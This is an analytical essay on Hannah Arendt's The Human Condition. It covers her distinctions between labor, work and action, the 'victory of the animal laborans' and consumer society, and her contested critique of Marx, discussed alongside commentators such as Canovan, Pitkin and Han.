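# Hannah Arendt on the victory of the animal laborans and consumer society

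## What does Arendt mean by labor, work, action and the animal laborans?

Hannah Arendt (1906–1975) was a German-born political thinker who fled the Nazis and settled in the United States in 1941. In *The Human Condition* (1958), she divides human activities other than thinking and contemplation into labor, work and action, and argues that the modern age has raised labor from the lowest rank to the highest. She calls the human being as a laboring creature *animal laborans*, Latin for "laboring animal", and titled the book's last section "The Victory of the Animal Laborans" (p. 320; all page numbers refer to the University of Chicago Press edition).

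*The Human Condition* grew out of Arendt's disagreement with Marx. In *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951) she had written a good deal about the antecedents of Nazi antisemitism and racism but nothing about the Marxist background of Stalin's rule. Margaret Canovan (1998) recounts in her introduction to *The Human Condition* that Arendt planned to fill this gap with a study of "Totalitarian Elements in Marxism", which she never wrote. She tried out some of its ideas in lectures on "Karl Marx and the Tradition of Political Thought" at Princeton in the fall of 1953. The book came out of a further series, "Vita Activa" (the active life), which she gave at the University of Chicago in April 1956 (p. 327). In a research proposal that Canovan quotes, probably from 1959, Arendt described the book as "a kind of prolegomena" to a political theory still to come. She explained that politics consists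 of action, which people usually confuse with labor and work, so she had to distinguish the three first. This is why much of the book is about labor and work.

### The three activities

Each activity corresponds to what Arendt calls a condition, a basic circumstance of human life on earth (p. 7). She does not think these conditions define human nature. People who emigrated to another planet would live under quite different conditions, and labor, work and action as we know them would no longer make sense there, but the emigrants would still be human (p. 10).

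For Arendt, labor is the activity that sustains life. The body grows, uses up what it takes in and decays, so somebody has to keep supplying it. People consume what labor produces almost at once, and the need returns. Arendt also counts cleaning and upkeep as labor, because dirt and weeds come back as hunger does. A stable stays clean after one cleaning only in the myth of Hercules (pp. 100–101). Labor therefore has no end of its own. People eat so that they can labor and labor so that they can eat, until they die (pp. 98, 143).

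Work corresponds to worldliness, the fact that people live among artificial things and not in bare nature. A carpenter starts with an image or a drawing of a table, takes wood from a tree that somebody had to kill, and stops when the table is finished (pp. 139–143). Only work has both a definite beginning and a definite, predictable end (pp. 143–144). The carpenter may build a second table next week, but for a reason outside the making itself, either because there is demand for more tables or because the carpenter has to earn a living. In the latter case, Arendt says, working coincides with laboring (p. 143). The same activity can therefore be both labor and work, so the distinction does not sort occupations into two lists.

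Action corresponds to plurality, the fact that many people share the earth, all human and no two the same (pp. 7–8). To act is to begin something new among them, and it nearly always requires speech, because without words nobody could tell who was acting or why (pp. 178–179). Action leaves behind stories, whereas work leaves objects. It also shows *who* somebody is, which Arendt distinguishes from *what* somebody is, the talents and failings that other people might share (pp. 179–181). An action may have a clear beginning, but it never has a predictable end, because it takes place among other people who have purposes of their own (pp. 144, 184). Someone who calls a public meeting knows when it started, but its results depend on everyone who attends and on people who only hear about it later.

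Most readers will find action easy to tell from labor and work. The distinction between labor and work is more unusual, and Arendt admits that earlier political thought and modern theories of labor offer very little to support it. Her main evidence is that the European languages, ancient and modern, have two unrelated words for what people now take to be one activity: *ponein* and *ergazesthai* in Greek, *laborare* and *facere* in Latin, *arbeiten* and *werken* in German. The noun "labor" also never names a finished thing, while "a work" does (p. 80). This evidence is weak, because speakers have long used the paired words as synonyms, as she grants. Even in the passage she takes from Aristotle about slaves and tame animals, who serve life's needs with their bodies, the verb is the one for work. The etymology shows at most that people once felt some difference between the two activities. Whether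 it is the difference Arendt has in mind depends on what labor and work produce.

### Bread and the table

Her example is a loaf of bread and a table. The bread will last hardly more than a day, while the table may outlive several generations of owners (p. 94). Baking and carpentry differ in how long their products last, which someone watching only the baker and the carpenter would miss, since both are skilled people getting tired at a trade. Arendt adds that the grain never quite disappears in the bread, whereas the tree has disappeared in the table (p. 103). Bread stays close to nature and soon returns to it when it is eaten or goes moldy, but a table remains separate from nature, at least for as long as people look after it.

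Shoes are a harder case because they wear out with use, so using them looks like consuming them slowly. Arendt replies that destruction is incidental to use but inherent in consumption, and that even a flimsy pair of shoes will not spoil if nobody wears it (p. 138). This is a better criterion than durability alone. A tin of soup can outlast a cheap chair, but the soup is meant to be eaten, while the chair breaks only as a side effect of use.

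Farmland is harder for her to classify, because years of plowing seem to turn a wilderness into a lasting product of labor. Arendt denies that they do, since a field goes wild again unless somebody labors on it year after year, while a true product of work needs only ordinary care (pp. 138–139). But thatched roofs and wooden bridges need a lot of care too, so the difference seems to be one of degree. The distinction is therefore sharp at the two ends and blurred in the middle. This damages her argument less than one might expect, because her complaint about modern life is that things have moved along this scale, and that people now go through houses, furniture and cars as if these were food (p. 126).

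### Why lasting things matter

Arendt uses "world" to mean the whole stock of lasting things, together with the affairs of the people who live among them, and not the earth or nature (p. 52). She explains it with a table again, now with people sitting around it. The table connects them and keeps them from falling over each other. If it vanished, as at a séance, nothing would separate them or relate them to each other (pp. 52–53). She thinks mass society is like that, and that it is hard to bear much more because people have lost what was between them than because there are so many of them.

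People change constantly in mood and body, but they can recover a sense of being the same person by returning to durable things, such as the same chair and the same table (p. 137). Durable things also let people compare what they see. When many people look at one object from different places and agree that it is the same object, they have their best assurance that it is real (pp. 57–58). Birth and death, as events in a biography, also require something that was there before a person arrived and will be there afterward. Otherwise there would be only the repeating life cycle of the species (pp. 96–97).

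Arendt's most important argument for politics concerns memory. Left to themselves, deeds and speeches are less durable than bread (p. 95). They last only if other people see, hear and remember them, and someone then turns the memory into a thing, such as a poem, a written record or a monument. People who act therefore need people who make things, above all poets, historians and monument-builders (p. 173). They also need a public space that is older than they are and will outlast them, because such a space cannot be built for one generation only (p. 55). Canovan considers this stable setting central to the book, and thinks that readers who find in it a simple call to heroic action have missed half of it. If she is right, Arendt's worry about consumption is that a society that uses up its tables like bread is also using up the means by which anyone could remember what its members did. This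 worry has little to do with thrift or good taste.

### Who is the animal laborans?

*Animal laborans* plays on the old definition of the human being as *animal rationale*, the reasoning animal. Arendt thinks the word "animal" fits her own term far better, because insofar as people labor, they are one of the animal species on earth, at best the highest (p. 84). She uses a different noun for the maker of lasting things, whom she calls *homo faber*, man the maker.

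Correia (2013), in *Quem é o animal laborans de Hannah Arendt?* ("Who is Hannah Arendt's animal laborans?"), finds at least three main meanings of *animal laborans* in Arendt's work. In the simplest sense, the term refers to a dimension of every human life. Everyone, including philosophers and statesmen, remains an *animal laborans* throughout life because everyone has a body that needs feeding.

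Arendt gives *animal laborans* another meaning in "Ideology and Terror" (1953), the essay in which, according to Correia, the term first appeared in print. There the *animal laborans* is a product of atomized society. Arendt describes people who have lost their place in politics and whom nobody recognizes any longer as makers. They are left only with the effort of keeping alive, which concerns no one else. She held that totalitarian government rests on this kind of loneliness, so the term was at first closely tied to her earlier subject, totalitarianism.

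In *The Human Condition*, *animal laborans* often stands for a mentality that judges everything by what it contributes to living and to the satisfaction of wants. Correia insists that this mentality coincides with no social class, so a banker may have it and a farmhand may not. He also calls it a paradoxical "way of life". In the classical sense, as Arendt explains in discussing Aristotle (pp. 12–13), people choose a way of life once they are free of necessity, but bodily need leaves no choice. Correia illustrates the mentality with an experiment he takes from Heidegger, in which somebody cuts off a bee's abdomen while it is sucking honey, and the bee goes on sucking while the honey runs out behind. An ordinary animal stops when it has had enough, but people who treat every desire as a need can keep moving the point at which they would be full.

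Arendt switches from one sense to another without warning, and some of her sentences are false or absurd if read in the wrong sense. For instance, she writes that the demand for happiness has only ever come from the *animal laborans*, and never from craftsmen or from people who act (p. 134). Craftsmen have bodies too, so *animal laborans* must mean an outlook here, not the dimension that everyone shares.

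The "victory" of the animal laborans is a change in how people rank activities, not the defeat of craftsmen or citizens by a group called laborers. Arendt is explicit that the society she describes came about through the emancipation of the laboring activity, which happened centuries before laborers gained political rights (p. 126). People now ask of any activity how it helps to secure the necessities of life and provide plenty of them. Presidents, kings and prime ministers, she says, think of their offices as jobs (p. 5). A judge or a violin-maker can do exactly what judges and violin-makers always did and still belong to the laboring society, provided that they and everyone around them regard it as a way of making a living. Arendt does not think people have lost their other capacities. They still make and build, and some still act, though fewer and fewer know either activity from their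 own experience (pp. 323–324).

Arendt writes of a "blessing" in labor that work cannot give (pp. 106–108), although she calls labor the least worldly of activities and its products futile. A maker who finishes something feels relief and a short-lived joy. In labor, effort and gratification follow each other as closely as producing food and eating it, and happiness accompanies the whole cycle, much as pleasure accompanies the functioning of a healthy body. For Arendt, this happiness is the human share in the sheer bliss of being alive. Her models are the patriarchs of the Old Testament, who toiled, had children and died "in a good old age", without needing fame or any assurance of an immortal soul. Many readers have nonetheless concluded that she looks down on labor, and Canovan notes that her treatment of the *animal laborans* made her unpopular with much of the left.

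Arendt even says there is no lasting happiness outside this cycle of exhaustion and recovery. Poverty ruins that happiness because exhaustion leads to misery rather than rest, and great riches ruin it because people who make no effort become bored instead of tired (p. 108). She hardly holds labor in contempt, but she still ranks it below speech and action. People who make others labor for them may live unjustly, but their lives are still human, whereas in her view a life without speech and action no longer is (p. 176). She objects to a society in which people know no good other than the one labor brings.

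Arendt argues that the modern age put labor above work and action, and so produced a society of jobholders, in which every activity counts as a way of making a living. This is also a consumers' society, which uses up even durable things as if they were food, and with them the world that people need to act and remember. If machines then freed such a society from labor, its members would no longer know of any higher activity that made the freedom worth having (pp. 4–5).

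## Is her criticism of Marx sound?

Arendt begins her chapter on labor by apologizing for criticizing Marx. By the 1950s many writers who had once made their living from his ideas had become professional anti-Marxists, and she disliked finding herself in their company (p. 79). She considered him the greatest modern theorist of labor. She mainly criticizes his idea that labor is what makes us human. On her reading, Marx held that labor, not God, created man, and that labor, not reason, distinguishes man from the other animals (p. 86).

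This idea is easy to confuse with the labor theory of value, which holds that the labor needed to produce a commodity determines what it is worth in exchange. Arendt rejects that theory too, but only in a few pages and on separate grounds. Her main criticism would stand even if the theory were true.

### Does labor create value?

For Arendt, a thing has value only in relation to other things that its owner could get for it. Value therefore arises only in the market, where others want things or ignore them, and labor, work, capital and material cannot put it into an object beforehand (p. 164). She takes from Locke a distinction between worth and marketable value. Sawing a leg off a table ruins its worth, but its market value can change without anybody touching it. In her view, economists such as Ricardo, who looked for an absolute value behind changing prices, were attempting the impossible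 (p. 165). She cites Marx himself in support, since he wrote that nobody produces values in isolation.

But this argument does little harm to Marx if he already agreed that value is social. In *Capital Vol. III* he writes that "Value is labour", by which he means a quantity of social labor, not something an isolated worker puts into a thing. He wanted to know why goods exchange in the proportions they do, and he thought labor time explained it. In *Theories of Surplus Value*, he credits the seventeenth-century economist William Petty with an early version of this explanation. In Petty's example, an ounce of silver is the natural price of a bushel of corn if bringing the silver from Peru to London takes as long as growing the corn. If easier mines yield two ounces for the same effort, corn at ten shillings is as cheap as it used to be at five.

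Even if value exists only in exchange, as Arendt claims, something outside the market may still govern the rate at which goods exchange. To rule that out, she would have to show that supply and demand fully explain the rate, but she assumes this by defining value as market value.

### From Locke to Marx

Arendt describes the rise of labor in three steps. Locke discovered that labor is the source of property, Adam Smith asserted that it is the source of wealth, and Marx made it the source of all productivity and the expression of our humanity (p. 101). She argues that all three credited labor with producing lasting things, which only work can do.

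Locke argued that people come to own what they mix their labor with, because a person's body belongs to that person alone (p. 111). But the things most useful to life soon spoil, so labor by itself could never produce much lasting property. Locke therefore had to bring in money, which doesn't spoil, a move Arendt calls a kind of *deus ex machina* (p. 102). Smith called the labor of "menial servants" unproductive because their services perish as soon as they are performed. He treated this as a defect of one kind of labor, whereas Arendt thinks leaving nothing behind is typical of all labor (pp. 86–87, 103). Her best example is Thorstein Veblen's claim that productive labor leaves "lasting evidence" in its material product, "commonly some article of consumption" (p. 102).

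Her case against Marx is weaker here. He writes that the labor process comes to its end in the product, and she objects that he has forgotten his own definition of labor as a metabolism between man and nature, in which the body immediately consumes the product (p. 103). But the two claims are compatible. A baker has finished making a loaf when it comes out of the oven, even though somebody will soon eat it and the cycle of baking and eating has no end.

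Arendt also credits Marx with locating productivity in the laboring body itself. Locke and Smith missed this because they were thinking about what people can own or exchange, which required durable products. People have strength left after producing enough to live on, and they can use this surplus to keep others alive as well (p. 88). Arendt recognizes this as fertility. Marx understood labor as the reproduction of one's own life and begetting as the production of another's, so that both belong to one fertile life process (p. 106). She thinks none of his predecessors or successors reached this depth, and that he agreed with the Hebrew and classical traditions, which both connected labor with giving birth. But she thinks he went wrong in making labor the essence of human beings.

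### Productive slavery or unproductive freedom

Arendt says a "fundamental contradiction" runs through Marx's thought from his youth to the third volume of *Capital* (p. 104). Marx calls labor an eternal necessity imposed by nature, and he also regards it as the most human activity, the one that sets people apart from animals. Yet he expects the revolution to free people from labor itself, not merely to free the laboring classes, because he thinks the realm of freedom begins only where labor stops. If all this is true, people are most human while necessity compels them to labor, and once they are free they no longer need the power that made them human. Arendt calls this a choice between "productive slavery and unproductive freedom" (p. 105).

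She does not attribute the contradiction to carelessness, and remarks that second-rate writers rarely contradict themselves so flagrantly. She rejects Edmund Wilson's explanation that Marx wrote sometimes as a scientific historian and sometimes as a moral prophet. She is harsher on the French philosopher Jules Vuillemin, who tried in 1949 to resolve the contradiction by arguing that labor only seems to spring from necessity and in fact realizes freedom. Arendt thought he was treating Marx's concepts as pieces of a jigsaw puzzle, with no regard for what labor is like (p. 104 n. 48).

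A simpler defense of Marx than Vuillemin's is that he did not expect labor to disappear. According to *Capital Vol. III*, people must wrestle with nature to satisfy their wants "under all possible modes of production". They can do so more freely if the producers jointly control the process, spend as little energy on it as possible and labor in conditions worthy of human beings, but this labor remains a realm of necessity. The "true realm of freedom" lies beyond it, can flourish only "with this realm of necessity as its basis", and requires a shorter working day.

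Marx says that people must always do some labor beyond their immediate needs, to insure against accidents and to provide for growing needs and a growing population. By his arithmetic, the working day could still become shorter. If people need nine hours to produce their subsistence and add three hours of surplus labor, the day lasts twelve hours. If higher productivity cuts the nine hours to three, they can do the same surplus labor in a six-hour day.

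In Marx's passage on the realm of freedom, freedom rests on necessity and does not supplant it. Arendt's quotations obscure this. In one footnote she quotes Marx as saying that the realm of freedom begins only where labor ceases, but an ellipsis replaces the words that limit this to labor determined by necessity and external purposes (p. 87 n. 17). She restores the limitation in her main text, but still writes that freedom can "supplant" necessity only when labor is abolished (p. 104).

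She has stronger evidence in *The German Ideology*, which Marx wrote with Engels in 1845–46. She quotes a sentence from it saying that the task is to abolish labor, not to free it (p. 87 n. 17). Marx and Engels were answering Max Stirner, who had hoped that labor would become free. They replied that it already was free in every civilized country, meaning that workers competed with one another to sell it. So the labor they wanted to abolish was wage labor. Arendt also quotes them as saying that the communist revolution does away with labor (p. 104 n. 49), but her ellipsis again omits a qualification, which is that the revolution is directed against the kind of activity that has existed so far. Elsewhere they complain that labor has lost all appearance of self-activity and keeps workers alive only by stunting them.

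So "abolishing labor" most likely means abolishing labor under compulsion. The two books still differ, because the young Marx hoped that producing the necessities of life would itself become free activity, whereas in *Capital* it never fully does. This is a real tension in his thought, but Arendt describes a different one.

Her other premise, that Marx defines human beings by the labor that necessity imposes, is also doubtful, and some of the evidence against it is in her own footnotes. She quotes an early manuscript in which Marx says that animals produce only under the pressure of immediate need, whereas human beings truly produce only when they are free from it (p. 102 n. 41). If this free production is what makes people human, a shorter working day gives them more time for it, and the dilemma disappears.

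### Bees, architects and silkworms

Arendt comments on the early manuscript that Marx is "obviously" talking about work there. She reads a more famous passage by Marx, from the first volume of *Das Kapital*, the same way. A bee building its cells puts many an architect to shame, he writes, but even the worst architect differs from the best bee because he imagines the building before he builds it. This is very close to Arendt's own account of the carpenter, who starts from an image of the table. She replies that Marx "no longer speaks of labor, but of work", and that he is not concerned with work (p. 99 n. 36).

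But the architect is part of Marx's definition of labor, not a digression from it. Just before the comparison, he sets aside the instinctive labor that resembles animal activity and says he is assuming labor in its exclusively human form. If Arendt counts every passage in which Marx describes making as a lapse from his real view, no passage could count against her.

Arendt makes a better point in the same footnote when she says that imagination plays no further part in Marx's theory of labor. He calculates necessary and surplus hours the same way whether the laborers bake bread or build houses. Marx's "labor" therefore includes what Arendt calls work, but he makes no use of the distinction between labor and work in his economics.

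Arendt ends the footnote with what she takes to be Marx's settled conviction, that Milton "produced *Paradise Lost* for the same reason a silk worm produces silk" (p. 100). In context, Marx is explaining that "productive" labor under capitalism is labor that yields surplus value for an employer, though read straight after the architect, the line sounds as if he had turned a poet into an insect. Milton, who later sold his poem for five pounds, was an unproductive laborer, while a hack in Leipzig who turns out economics handbooks to a publisher's orders is a productive one. Milton resembles the silkworm because nobody ordered the poem from him, and writing it was "an activity of his nature". In another version of the passage, in *Economic Works of Karl Marx 1861-1864*, Marx calls the poem "the expression of his own nature". He adds that a singer who sings like a bird becomes productive once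 an entrepreneur hires her to make money.

Marx's comparison of Milton to a silkworm praises Milton's freedom from outside purposes, which counts against Arendt's reading. The dates also count against it. She writes that Marx "remained convinced" of the comparison despite occasional hesitations, but he wrote it in 1861–63, before he published the passage about the architect in 1867.

The context also shows that Arendt is wrong to say Marx shared Smith's contempt for servants who leave nothing behind (p. 86). Marx counts a tailor as unproductive when he makes trousers at a customer's house but productive when he makes the same trousers for a merchant, so the distinction does not depend on durability. The distinction is also not Marx's own ideal of useful labor, since he says that only a narrow-minded bourgeois confuses what is productive for capital with what is productive in general.

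Even so, the example supports one of Arendt's complaints. Marx distinguishes Milton from the hack by whom they wrote for, not by how long their works lasted. Arendt would have started with the fact that people still read *Paradise Lost*, while the handbook was probably out of date within a few years.

### Can anyone humanize labor?

In Arendt's own time, the French sociologist Georges Friedmann called for a "humanism of labor", a more modest counterpart to Marx's hope that people might do necessary labor in conditions worthy of human beings. Nicholas Smith argues in *Arendt's Anti-Humanism of Labour* that readers have compared Arendt with Marx so often that they have overlooked Friedmann as her second opponent.

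Friedmann was reacting to Frederick Taylor, the American engineer who broke factory jobs into small, timed movements and looked for the one best way to perform each. Later studies found that beyond a certain point, dividing work this way harmed workers and reduced output. Friedmann concluded that even a simple task involves the whole person. He wanted workers to rotate between jobs, learn how the entire process fits together, have a say in planning it, and take some pride in their contribution. He accepted that craftsmanship would not return to mass production, but thought the same technology allowed better and worse jobs.

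Arendt called the phrase "humanism of labor" a contradiction in terms. She wrote that the craftsman had vanished from the factory long before automation, and that the remaining laborers might have excellent reasons for self-respect but could not find them in their work (p. 149 n. 12). Nicholas Smith reconstructs how she would answer each reform. A worker who moves between stations still needs the same quick, repetitive reflexes. Cooperation on the line only coordinates bodies, as in an ancient labor gang, even if the workers manage themselves. Labor's only joy is the bodily rhythm of effort and rest, which a manager's recognition cannot provide. Arendt also suspected that the fashion for "human relations" in industry was a way of getting people to work harder. Friedmann is vulnerable to this charge because he recommended well-integrated workers as more productive.

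Arendt and Friedmann disagree most deeply about where the monotony comes from. Arendt holds that labor is the easiest activity to mechanize because it already has the repetitive rhythm of the life process (p. 146). Friedmann attributes the monotony to how managers divide up the tasks, which they could do differently. His view seems stronger, because a task can be repetitive without one person having to repeat it all day.

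Arendt cites a German investigation in which about 90 percent of workers preferred monotonous tasks because they could think of something else while working (p. 146 n. 8). This suggests that many workers would not have welcomed Friedmann's more demanding jobs. But these workers also had minds that the job did not use, which is what Friedmann meant by a whole human being on the assembly line.

Factory production raises a problem for Arendt's distinction between labor and work. Assembly-line workers endlessly repeat a few movements to make cars that last for years. A cook plans, prepares and finishes a meal that is gone an hour later. If the durability of the product is the criterion, making the cars is work and cooking the meal is labor, but the character of the activity suggests the opposite. As Nicholas Smith points out, Arendt also characterizes labor by the needs it serves and by the place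 where it belongs. She acknowledges mixed cases when she speaks of work processes "performed in the mode of laboring" (p. 146), but she does not say there which criterion should settle them.

Her distinction is much more convincing about products than about activities, and so is her criticism of Marx. She is right that he hardly asks what becomes of things once people have made them (p. 108). In *Capital*, he makes freedom depend on common control, little effort, decent conditions and a short working day. A society could have all of these and still use up its houses and furniture as fast as its bread. But she does not show that he contradicted himself, or that necessary labor can never become a decent human activity.

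## How did labor come to rule, and what happened to thought and action?

Labor appears late in Arendt's history of its rise. For most of the last chapter of *The Human Condition*, the maker, *homo faber*, seems to be winning. She finds this easy to understand, since the modern age began with an instrument, the telescope. But she is puzzled about why people so quickly ranked labor above making (p. 306).

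### From the telescope to the life process

Her argument in sections 41 to 45 (pp. 289–325) has roughly seven steps.

1. Making took the place of contemplation. Ancient and medieval philosophers had ranked contemplation, the motionless beholding of truth, above every activity. Then Galileo used a telescope, a thing made by human hands, to learn what nobody could learn by merely looking. People concluded that they had to do something in order to know. Experimenters went furthest, because they produced the very events they observed (pp. 290, 295).

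2. Scientists turned from things to processes. They asked how something came about, where earlier thinkers had asked what it was or why it existed. A carpenter saws and glues for the sake of the table, but scientists make things in order to learn, so the product is only a by-product (pp. 296–297). Makers who adopted this outlook lost the fixed model that had told them what to make and whether they had made it well (p. 307).

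3. Usefulness lost its standard. A useful thing has to be useful for something, and for the old maker this was a world of things in use. Once people saw themselves mainly as makers of tools for making more tools, each thing was useful only for producing the next. Jeremy Bentham, the English founder of utilitarianism, replaced usefulness with happiness, the sum of pleasures minus pains. People feel pleasure and pain within themselves, whatever becomes of the things around them (pp. 307–309).

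4. Survival became the real aim. If pleasure were truly the highest good, Arendt argues, its modern advocates would have needed a radical justification of suicide. They offered none, so she concludes that pleasure and pain mattered to them as means of keeping individuals or mankind alive (p. 311).

5. Life already held the highest rank. The ancients had prized the lasting world and despised slaves for preferring slavery to death. Christians reversed this, because they believed that each person could live forever while the world would perish. They came to regard suicide as worse than murder. They did not glorify labor, though, and Thomas Aquinas thought that someone who could live by begging had no duty to labor. When modern thinkers dropped contemplation, they left life as the highest good (pp. 313–319).

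6. Only the species could still be immortal. Modern doubt deprived people of certainty about an afterlife, but they did not turn back to the world, which they trusted less than ever. The one thing that might last forever was the life process of mankind (pp. 320–321).

7. Marx removed personal motives. Classical economists had assumed that all people follow their own interests, and self-interest is at least somebody's motive. Marx replaced it with the interests of classes. In what he called "socialized mankind", a single collective interest would remain, and individuals would labor to keep themselves and their families alive as parts of one life process (pp. 42 n. 35, 321).

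Arendt's argument about suicide is the weakest. Bentham wanted the greatest happiness of the greatest number, so his followers have to count the grief a suicide causes others. Hume, whom Arendt quotes on pain two pages earlier, even defended suicide in an essay. But she doesn't need this argument, because the Christian inheritance would be enough to explain why life ranks so high.

The step about Marx depends on a reading of him that is open to doubt, as is her criticism of him elsewhere. This doubt matters less because she finds the same idea in the liberal economists. They needed an "invisible hand" to harmonize everyone's interests, which already assumes that society as a whole has one interest. She takes this point from the Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal, who called the assumption a "communistic fiction" (pp. 43–44). In her view, Marx saw correctly where society was heading but wrongly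 thought that getting there would take a revolution and that freedom would follow (p. 45).

Arendt does not present the seven steps as inevitable. She can imagine an entirely different development if Galileo's discovery had come seventeen hundred years earlier, when people still valued the world above life (p. 319). She also warns against explaining the outcome by ideas alone (p. 313). The warning is necessary because nearly everyone in the seven steps is a scientist, a philosopher or a theologian, and their ideas alone don't explain how peasants became day laborers.

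### Did society swallow people?

At the beginning of the same chapter, Arendt describes how peasants lost their land during the Reformation, an unforeseen result of rulers seizing the property of churches and monasteries (pp. 251–252). People who had held a place of their own in the world now lived from hand to mouth and had little time to care about anything but survival. Earlier expropriations had only transferred wealth to new owners, but this time the owners put it back into production, which led to more expropriation and more wealth (p. 255).

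Arendt thinks this process can continue only as long as nothing durable interferes with it (p. 256). Her example is West Germany after the Second World War, where bombing had destroyed so much that production could start afresh, and a boom followed. She writes that under modern conditions conservation, rather than destruction, brings ruin (pp. 252–253).

Arendt uses "the social" to mean the realm in which housekeeping and making a living have become public business. Hanna Pitkin, in *The Attack of the Blob* (1998), objects that Arendt turns society into an agent that swallows people. The title fits the science-fiction horror films of the 1950s, and Knutson, reviewing the book, finds their mood in Arendt's concept too. Pitkin asks why a thinker who so clearly wanted to empower people developed a concept that makes them look powerless (quoted in Hyvönen 2014, *Tentative Lessons of Experience*).

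Arendt's text gives Pitkin plenty of support, in sentences that mention no people. Arendt writes that the social realm has an irresistible tendency to "devour" politics and private life, and that mass society "has devoured all strata of the nation" (p. 45). Two pages later, she describes politics and private life as incapable of defending themselves (p. 47).

Canovan reads the history very differently. She points out that Marx saw the upheaval of the modern economy as part of an inevitable process, whereas Arendt traces it to the unintended effects of particular people's actions, above all the expropriations. Arendt supports this reading when she says that history is a story of events and not of forces (p. 252), and that the modern age began by cutting people off from the world "very much against the intentions of all the actors" (p. 253).

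Canovan is right about how the process began, but Pitkin's objection still applies to how it continued. After the expropriations, Arendt seldom says who reinvested the wealth, who passed the laws or who could have stopped. A process can be hard to stop without being a monster. A mill owner who refuses to reinvest may lose customers to one who does, so both keep reinvesting although neither wanted the overall result. This kind of explanation would have suited her view of action, but she hardly ever gives one.

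Hyvönen defends Arendt by arguing that "the social" is a tentative essay in understanding, not part of a rigid system. This may excuse an unfinished concept, but it does not identify who did what. Pitkin looks for the concept's source partly in Arendt's life, an approach the *Boston Review* describes as psychoanalytic. Even if this explains why Arendt wrote as she did, it does not settle whether her historical account is true.

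### From action to functioning

According to Arendt, people came to understand each activity in terms of a lower one. They first understood action as a kind of making. Canovan gives the example of Mussolini, who admired Lenin as an artist working in men as others work in marble or metal. Then people came to see making as only a more complicated form of laboring, one more function of the life process. Thought became "reckoning with consequences", Hobbes's phrase for working out what follows from what (p. 322).

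Suppose residents of a town campaign to reopen a library. In Arendt's terms they are acting, because they are starting something together and nobody knows how it will end. Someone who understands action as making sees a project with a goal, a plan and people to manage. Someone who also understands making as laboring asks whether the library will help residents find jobs or relax after work. The library may open either way, but this last observer can no longer say why anyone would want it for its own sake.

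Arendt considers even "laboring" too lofty a word for what people do in the last stage of this development, the society of jobholders. It requires only "a sheer automatic functioning" from them, as though the life of the individual had sunk into that of the species. The only decision left to them is to "let go", to give up their individuality and stop feeling the pain and trouble of living (p. 322). An official might work this way for thirty years, processing applications correctly but never beginning anything.

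Arendt says earlier that a laboring society judges people by the functions they perform. It values their labor power highly, but in the same way it values a machine (pp. 162–163). In the Hannah Arendt Center's *Machine-man and man-machines in the last stage of the laboring society* (2013), Gregor Fitzi describes her jobholder as a "machine-man." He observes that planners in aging societies hoped to replace missing workers with robots, which are likewise defined by their function, without considering other ways to organize society.

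Behaviorists explain behavior as the result of conditioning, without referring to purposes or initiative. For Arendt, the trouble with their theories is "not that they are wrong but that they could become true" (p. 322). The theories are wrong about what people are capable of, but they describe some trends in modern society very well, and people who only ever do what others expect of them would fit them perfectly.

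Early in *The Human Condition*, Arendt distinguishes action from behavior, by which she means following the patterns that others expect. Economics could become a science, she says, only when most people followed such patterns and the rest counted as abnormal (p. 42). The "behavioral sciences" later extended the same assumption from buying and selling to the whole of life (p. 45). She connects this with population size, because in a large population statistical laws hold better, deviations even out, and a single deed has less chance of changing anything (p. 43).

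In the argument from numbers, Arendt confuses steady averages with conformity. The number of marriages in a large country may hardly change from one year to the next, although every couple has thought hard about getting married. Averages become steadier as populations grow, even if nobody conforms. To show that people conform more, Arendt needs evidence of pressure on individuals, such as the conventions of the eighteenth-century salons that Rousseau rebelled against (pp. 39–41). Those salons were small, and such evidence has nothing to do with the law of large numbers.

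The Korean-born philosopher Byung-Chul Han raises a different objection in *The Burnout Society*. He thinks that people today don't resemble Arendt's jobholder, because they are overactive and nervous to the point of exhaustion and don't give up their individuality to merge with the species. Han writes that the late-modern ego "stands utterly alone", in a passage quoted in TheCollector's *Are We Living in Byung-Chul Han's Burnout Society?*

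Han is right about the mood. Arendt's words "dazed" and "tranquilized" may have suited the 1950s, but they do not describe someone who answers office email at midnight and tracks their sleep to perform better the next day. This person may still be passive in the sense that matters to Arendt, because being busy is not the same as beginning something. She also says that modern people were thrown back upon themselves when they lost the certainty of an afterlife (p. 320), which is close to Han's lonely ego. But her claim that functioning requires people to give up their individuality does not hold, because Han's exhausted worker functions very well while thinking about little except their own individuality.

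### Thought, cognition and computers

In a passage on works of art (pp. 170–172), Arendt divides what people loosely call thinking into thought, cognition and logical reasoning. She accepts that machines would think better than people if thinking were only reckoning, but she denies that it is.

Thought has no aim outside itself and produces no results. It inspires works of art, but artists have to interrupt it to make them, and philosophers have to interrupt it to write. It goes on as long as life does, and whether it has any meaning is as unanswerable as whether life has any.

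Cognition is how people acquire and store knowledge, chiefly in the sciences. It has a definite aim and stops when it achieves it. It can also fail, just as a carpenter fails if he makes a two-legged table. Arendt therefore compares cognition to work and says that scientific results become part of the human world like any other made thing.

Logical reasoning means deducing conclusions from axioms, bringing cases under general rules and producing consistent chains of statements. Arendt compares this "brain power" to the labor power of the body. Intelligence tests measure it much as other tests measure physical strength. It also works by compulsion, in that a healthy person cannot help admitting that two and two make four, just as nobody can help getting hungry.

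Thought also resembles labor, which complicates Arendt's comparison of labor with logical reasoning. By her own account, thought is as "relentless and repetitive as life itself" (p. 171) and leaves nothing behind. She evidently considers this endlessness a less important likeness than the compulsion that logical reasoning shares with labor.

For Arendt, computers perform only logical reasoning. She regards them, like all machines, as substitutes for labor power. They break an operation down into its simplest motions, for instance by replacing multiplication with repeated addition, and they surpass us because they are much faster. If human beings were merely animals with superior brain power, she says, these machines would be *homunculi*, artificial little men. In her view, the "giant computers" prove only that Hobbes was wrong to consider reckoning the highest human capacity. This kind of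 brain power, she concludes, cannot build a world (p. 172).

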